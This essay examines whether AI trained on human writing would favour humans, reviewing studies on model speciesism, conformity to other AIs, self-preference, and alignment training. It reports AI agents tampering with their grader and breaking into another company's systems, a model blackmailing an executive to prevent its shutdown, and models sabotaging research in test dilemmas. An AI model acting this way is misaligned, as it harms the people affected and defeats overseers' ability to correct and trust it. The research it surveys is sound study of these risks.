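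The model leaves out developers' ability to train a system directly to be helpful. It also shows why accurate judgment matters, though such judgment may be hard to achieve. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 helped break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

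Heylighen argues that AI has no reason to want to dominate anyone, because developers select it for being useful, whereas natural selection made animals selfish and competitive. The OpenAI evaluation suggests that this is too optimistic. An AI without an evolved desire for power can still do harm if harmful actions help it complete a task or get a better grade.

### The other routes

People respond to apes partly because apes look like them. An AI that had learned from human language might respond in a similar way to anything that communicates like a person, whether or not it is one. Oliver Habryka, who joined the exchange between Christiano and Soares, suggested that an AI might prefer an idealized version of whatever it liked about humans, perhaps a mind better suited to producing internet text.

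If an AI cared about beings for their intelligence, it would put more intelligent AIs ahead of humans. If it cared about their capacity to suffer, humans would count however limited their intelligence, and other AIs would count only if they could feel. The Americans in Caviola and Allen's survey leaned toward judging by capacity to suffer when they ranked digital humans below chimpanzees. A model that learned this attitude would probably favor people over AIs it believed felt nothing.

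Even an AI that cared about people might not help them in ways they would want. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who devote themselves to ants. If these humans are limited to actions that ants can recognize, they can lead a sick ant away from the colony but cannot use an antifungal drug. If they are allowed to do whatever gives them the satisfaction of defending ants, they might farm anteaters and release them near the nests so they can kill the anteaters. Conitzer acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, since ants did not create humans. But people already face a mild version of the problem with apes. Nobody could ask the chimpanzees at Alamogordo whether the chance of a better life in Louisiana was worth the risk of the journey.

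An AI would also know the moral arguments for caring about weaker beings. The argument from family duty is weaker for an AI than for people, because an AI shares no biological ancestors with humans. Unlike apes, humans could instead appeal to gratitude, because they made AI. But one reader of *Are We Their Chimps?* felt no debt to a creator and, given proof of one, would try to replace Him with something better, since "He is not my responsibility." An appeal to human suffering doesn't depend on kinship or gratitude. Any of these arguments might still fail to change what an AI does, since people heard good arguments for sparing apes long before they acted on them.

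Chimpanzees benefited when laboratories no longer needed them, because the laboratories had been using them in harmful ways, but humans might not benefit when AI no longer needs them. AI systems now rely on people for electricity, hardware and repairs, which gives people some protection. Soares compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after cars replaced them. People keep the remaining horses mostly because they like having them around. An AI that neither needed people nor liked having them around could harm them without any hostility, just as a company can harm orangutans by clearing their forest to plant oil palms.

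### Whose side would it be on?

Human writing gives an AI two reasons to put humans first. The first is species-absolutism, the view that humans matter most no matter who is judging. The second is species-relativism, the view that every being should put its own kind first, but it is not obvious which kind an AI would consider its own.

Suppose an AI controls a city's electricity supply, and a storm leaves only enough for either a hospital or a data center full of AI systems. Suppose also that those systems have as much to lose as the patients do.

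| Principle the AI has learned | Whom it counts as its own kind | What it keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Species-absolutism | Makes no difference | Hospital |
| Species-relativism | Other AIs | Data center |
| Species-relativism | Humans | Hospital |

An AI could learn either principle from people, since the participants in Caviola and colleagues' experiments were divided between them. Developers could easily miss which one it had learned. If a human engineer asked it where to send the electricity, it would recommend the hospital under either principle, because the engineer is human. The difference would appear only when the AI made the decision for itself.

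The hope that AI will treat humans as relatives depends on species-relativism, because the AI would have to favor people for being its own kind. Teaching an AI that family comes first would therefore backfire if it came to see other AIs as its family. Williams's defense of human loyalty has the same weakness. If humans may side with one another simply because humans matter to them, it is hard to see why AIs may not do the same.

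An AI that followed species-absolutism could put people first without feeling related to them. But it might conclude, as many critics of speciesism have, that ranking humans above everyone else is only a human bias. If it then gave equal weight to equal interests, it would have no reason to prefer the hospital to the data center and might choose between them at random.

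## How language models value humans, animals and other AIs

Researchers have asked language models many of the questions that psychologists ask people about humans and animals, and have tested whether models trust or prefer other AIs. Nobody has let an AI make a real choice between human and AI interests, such as whether a hospital or a data center gets power in a blackout. The models' answers depend heavily on how a question describes the beings involved and on what the prompt tells the model about itself. Little in them looks like a sense of kinship with humans or with other AIs.

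### A human, a chimpanzee and two boats

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked seven models whether to save a human or a chimpanzee when both have a fatal disease and there is medicine for only one. They asked each question 50 times, using a seven-point scale whose midpoint meant that saving either was equally right. When the two had equal mental capacities, all seven models chose the midpoint, whereas most people would save the human. When the chimpanzee had the greater capacities, five models favored the chimpanzee, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick stayed at the midpoint. When the human had the greater capacities, every model except Llama 4 Maverick favored the human, more decisively than people do.

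The same models seemed to favor humans far more in the dilemma about two sinking boats. They nearly always chose to save one human over 100 dogs or 100 pigs. Adults choose the human less consistently, and most children save the 100 dogs.

Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models base their answers on mental capacity in both cases. The boat questions include no information about it, so a model may assume the human has more. But a model could also favor the human because humans live longer, or because other people may depend on them.

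The models may also have recognized what kind of question they were answering. The chimpanzee dilemma states that the two patients have identical capacities, as a philosophy exercise might, and many philosophers would answer "equally right". The researchers assume that the questionnaires were in the models' training data. They also admit that models might give just as much weight to an irrelevant trait if the description drew attention to it.

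The models did not copy the most common human answer. They may have picked up a minority view from writers who criticize speciesism, or become more even-handed when developers trained them to avoid bias, but the study cannot show which.

### Recognizing speciesism without condemning it

Models also score lower than people on speciesism when the questions are about general principles. On a standard questionnaire, with questions such as whether chimpanzees should have basic legal rights, Americans average about 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean more speciesism. The models scored between 1.8 and 3.3.

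Language models gave more conventional answers to questions about everyday uses of animals. Jotautaitė and colleagues compiled 1,003 statements in which someone casually mentions such a use, such as by praising the softness of a new pigskin jacket. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the statements and three people checked them. The researchers asked 17 models whether each statement was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models called 86 percent of the statements speciesist but only 34 percent morally wrong.

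The models judged 49 percent of the statements about fur to be wrong, compared with 38 percent for hunting, 30 percent for leather and 28 percent for meat. Western societies disapprove of these practices in roughly the same order.

In another test, four models had to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating an animal. They objected 95 percent of the time when the animal was a cat, a dog or a dolphin, but went along with the sentence 59 percent of the time when it was a pig, a cow or a chicken, although Gemini 1.5 Pro usually objected. The models seem to have learned which animals English-speaking people eat. Mental capacity does not explain the difference, since few people who have studied both dogs and pigs would rate dogs' mental capacity far higher.

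A model can therefore treat a chimpanzee and a human as equals in a thought experiment and still help someone write a cheerful piece about slaughtering pigs. People are inconsistent in much the same way, and questionnaire answers don't reliably predict what people or models will do.

The results also varied between versions of the same model. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet judged 30, 19 and 21 percent of the statements wrong. The share fell by about six percentage points with each new version of Gemini. Several generations of models have come out since then, so these figures are a poor guide to how current models would answer.

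### If a more capable AI judged people by their capacities

Five of the seven models preferred a more capable chimpanzee to a less capable human. If differences in capacity also explain why one human outweighs 100 dogs, a sufficiently capable AI could outweigh 100 people.

However, the chimpanzee dilemmas don't quite test this. They describe both patients as equally able to suffer, so they cannot show how a model would choose between a person and a highly intelligent machine that feels nothing. They also involve only fairly limited minds. A model might give great weight to self-awareness but little to further intelligence, in which case being less intelligent than an AI would not put humans at a disadvantage. Caviola and colleagues' second experiment with people, which included minds above the typical human level, would be a better test for models.

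Weighting by capacity could harm some people even if no AI ever becomes more capable than humans. Nearly all the models also favored the more capable patient when both were human, and they did so much more strongly than people do. A hospital that asked such a model which patient to treat first might get advice that discriminates against people with intellectual disabilities.

### Trusting the answers of other AIs

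Most of the research on whether models favor their own kind measures whether they trust or prefer what other AIs produce. An AI may do so without giving any weight to the other AIs' welfare, just as people trust a calculator's arithmetic more than a friend's without caring what happens to the calculator.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adapted a classic experiment on peer pressure. They gave 12 models questions about line lengths, science and logic, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The researchers counted how often a model gave up its own answer for the wrong one, and varied what they told it about the other participants.

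| What the model was told about the others | How often it adopted their wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.3% |
| They are AI assistants like it | 17.4% |
| They are humans | 11.8% |
| They are in its own color group | 16.4% |
| They are in the other color group | 4.2% |
| They are from its own model family | 16.4% |
| They are GPT models, from another family | 6.9% |

Models followed other AIs more often than unlabeled participants. The rate for humans was lower, but it did not differ significantly from the rate for unlabeled participants, so there was no clear evidence that being labeled human made models less likely to follow a participant. Soffer and colleagues suggest that developers train models to defer to people, or that models already assume unlabeled participants in a study are human.

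The color groups are the best reason not to interpret the preference for AIs as a feeling of kinship. The researchers arbitrarily assigned the models to a blue or a green group, yet a majority from a model's own group was almost as persuasive as a majority of AIs. A majority from the other group was much less persuasive than a majority of humans. People show the same pattern more strongly. In a 1990 study that Soffer and colleagues used as their template, people conformed to a wrong answer 32 percent of the time when nobody mentioned groups, 58 percent when it came from their own group and 8 percent when it came from another.

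When the researchers asked the models to reason before answering, the models conformed half as often, and whether the others were AIs or humans no longer made a significant difference. All 12 were models that anyone can download. The leading commercial systems usually reason before they answer, so they might not show this difference at all.

AI agents that work together for longer may develop stronger loyalties. Soffer and colleagues cite an investigation of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which found that they had begun to call themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and pressed one another to conform. Those agents shared a task and were in constant contact, which also creates loyalty among unrelated people, so the break-in is weak evidence that AIs side with one another simply because they are AIs.

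### Loyalty to a name

Some of a model's preferences depend on what it is told about itself, even when that information is false. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to put one of two names next to each word in lists of good words, such as "love," and bad words, such as "war." When used through their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude each matched the good words with its own name and the bad words with a rival's between 87 and 98 percent of the time.

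The researchers then repeated the test with GPT-4o through the interface programmers use, and the preference disappeared. There, the model gets no opening instruction giving its name, and when asked, it readily said it was a version of Claude. Lehr and colleagues could therefore tell GPT-4o either that it was ChatGPT or that it was a competing model. The table shows how often its choices favored the first name in each pair, with 50 percent meaning no preference.

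| Pair | Told it is ChatGPT | Told it is Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT or Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI or Google | 97.9% | 10.0% |
| Sam Altman or Sundar Pichai | 38.0% | 9.0% |

Of the results from these experiments, the second and third rows come closest to measuring how a model regards its makers. OpenAI built GPT-4o, but the model favored Google over OpenAI when it was told that it was Gemini. It preferred Pichai, who runs Google, to Altman, who runs OpenAI, in both conditions, though less strongly when it was told that it was ChatGPT. Models that were told they were Kingo, an AI the researchers had invented, preferred the fictitious company that had supposedly trained them. The models favored whoever they were told had made them, and their real origin made little difference.

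Human feelings about siblings also follow cues, but those usually come from growing up together, whereas one sentence was enough for these models. If a model's regard for humanity worked the same way, a developer could create it by telling the model that it was humanity's child, and anyone else who could write the model's instructions could remove it.

The preference also affected practical advice, but much less. GPT-4o rated job applicants on a seven-point scale. When told that it was ChatGPT, it gave 5.17 to an applicant who had praised ChatGPT and 4.98 to one who had praised Gemini. When told that it was Gemini, it slightly preferred the applicant who had praised Gemini. In a similar test, GPT-4o rated the safety of medical chatbots. When told that it was Gemini, it gave 5.12 to a chatbot powered by Gemini and 4.57 to one powered by GPT. Across all such tests, a randomly chosen pair of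 ratings would favor the option connected with the model's supposed identity about 66 percent of the time. Telling the models to be neutral hardly changed this.

Lehr and colleagues worry that future systems could be biased toward their own continued operation. That is a reasonable concern, but an AI that favors only itself would not favor other AIs over people. GPT-4o assigned nearly all the negative words to rival AIs.

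### A shared taste for AI-written text

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, found that language models prefer AI-written descriptions to human-written ones. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. The same models then chose between the human version and an AI version for each item. For products, models chose the AI version 26 to 59 percentage points more often than human judges did. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the human judges.

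A reanalysis by Żatuchin (2026), *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found no clear sign that models favored their own writing. It calculated how much more often each model chose its own descriptions than their general appeal and the model's general preference for AI text would predict. The difference averaged 1.9 percentage points and was not statistically significant. In 4 of 15 cases, a model favored its own descriptions more than any other model did, compared with 3 expected by chance. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a preference of five percentage points, but not a much smaller one.

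The models may simply favor a certain style. Żatuchin cites research in which models judging texts gave higher scores to wording they could easily predict, whoever wrote it. That resembles Ragusa's suggestion that people favor animals whose faces they can read without effort. A person who wrote in the same style as an AI would presumably benefit too, so the preference responds to resemblance and does not require a sense of common origin.

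Laurito and colleagues fear that models' preference for AI-written text will put human workers at a disadvantage in markets where AI systems make many of the choices. For example, a company that lets a model sort job applications may reject people who wrote their own, even though nobody at the company intended that and the model has no hostility toward humans.

### Human lives against AI interests

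None of those experiments asked a model to sacrifice a person for an AI. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, came closer by having models choose between many pairs of outcomes. Researchers can use such choices to calculate a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. They can then calculate exchange rates, such as how many human lives a model values as much as one AI. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models have coherent values their developers did not plan, and reported cases in which a model valued itself above humans.

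It is hard to know how far to trust such exchange rates. In the chimpanzee dilemmas, models chose the midpoint whenever the two patients had equal capacities. When a model must pick one of two outcomes, it has no midpoint to choose, so a trivial habit that makes it pick the same one every time will look like a strong preference. Żatuchin also found that the order of the options typically decided about 40 percent of the choices in Laurito and colleagues' data where that order was recorded. Researchers can show each pair in both orders, but averaging the results then makes real preferences look weaker than they are.

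Tests of how models behave are more informative, even if the situation is fictional. In one such test by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, a model managing a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes typical reasoning from a model instructed to serve American interests. The model argued that it could not serve those interests if it was shut down, so it had to prevent the shutdown.

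This model was prepared to harm an executive to keep running, but it did not claim that its own life mattered more than his marriage. It was trying to complete its task, and the executive was an obstacle to that. An AI could therefore be dangerous to people without placing any value on AIs.

### Training a model to behave well

Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, a document that describes and explains the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The version published in January 2026 calls Claude a new kind of entity, created by humans and deeply shaped by the record of human civilization. It says that Claude need not feel like an outsider to that civilization or see humans and AIs as opposing camps. Like *Are We Their Chimps?*, the constitution appeals to a common history, but Anthropic tells Claude about the connection instead of leaving Claude to discover it.

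Whether such training works in unfamiliar situations matters more than how a model describes its relation to people. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of them on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the AI thinking about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

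Much less training on a quite different kind of example worked equally well. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. None of them shows an AI resisting the temptation to blackmail anyone, so the model must have applied what it learned about advising people to its own behavior. Models trained this way also did better on a broader set of alignment tests than models trained on dilemmas like those in the test.

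In another experiment, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In related runs, the benefits of such documents persisted through reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model gets rewards for good results.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reported less success with a similar idea. OpenAI started with a model that had learned only to predict text. It trained one version on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well, a second on the same number about AIs that behaved badly, and a third on neither set. After all three received reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, the first version gave the best answers to questions that closely resembled the documents. But in tests where the models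 acted as agents, the three did about equally well. On a test of concern for people's long-term well-being, the version trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs.

The two companies used different documents and models, so their results may not conflict. Anthropic's documents explained the reasons for good behavior and described a particular character, whereas OpenAI's were mostly about AIs choosing between two actions. OpenAI also left out the safety training that commercial models get. Still, the comparison suggests that training a model on many stories about AIs that care about people is not enough to make it care about them.

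Anthropic has since become more cautious about its own methods. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He adds that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it harder to tell from their answers why they behave as they do. A model that says it cares about humanity may be repeating what it learned to say about itself. In a small example of this problem, Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

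### Human writing or later training?

The hope that AI will care about humans because it learned from them depends on what a model picks up from human writing, before developers train it to behave in a particular way. The tests of finished models cannot isolate the effect of human writing, because every answer reflects both stages of training. For example, all seven models in the chimpanzee dilemma treated the two patients as equals, but this could have come from the writing of human philosophers or from the developers' rules about fairness.

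The best available clue comes from situations that the later training did not cover. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 resorted to blackmail mainly because its safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations rather than tasks in which it acted on its own. They suggest that, in the unfamiliar situation, it treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs usually do in fiction. It was also more likely to misbehave when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

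If they are right, a model inherits people's fears about AI from human writing, as well as their ideas about kindness. Stories in which a machine turns on its makers are much more common than stories in which it looks after them as people look after elderly parents. An AI might therefore follow the wrong kind of story in a situation it wasn't trained for, and the more power it had, the more unfamiliar its situation would be.

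A model's early training can also affect what it learns later. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different principles, then gave both identical training in how to behave, and the models ended up with different values. This makes it harder to attribute a model's concern for people to either human writing or later training, because the effect of one may depend on the other.

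None of these studies compares how the same model values humans, animals and AIs before and after its later training. Researchers could save a copy of a model at each stage of training and give every copy the chimpanzee dilemma, the sinking boats and a choice between a person and an AI. The earliest copy would be the hardest to test because it has learned only to continue a text. Its choice might depend on the text's style, so that it saves the human when the text resembles a newspaper article and the chimpanzee when it resembles Peter Singer's writing.
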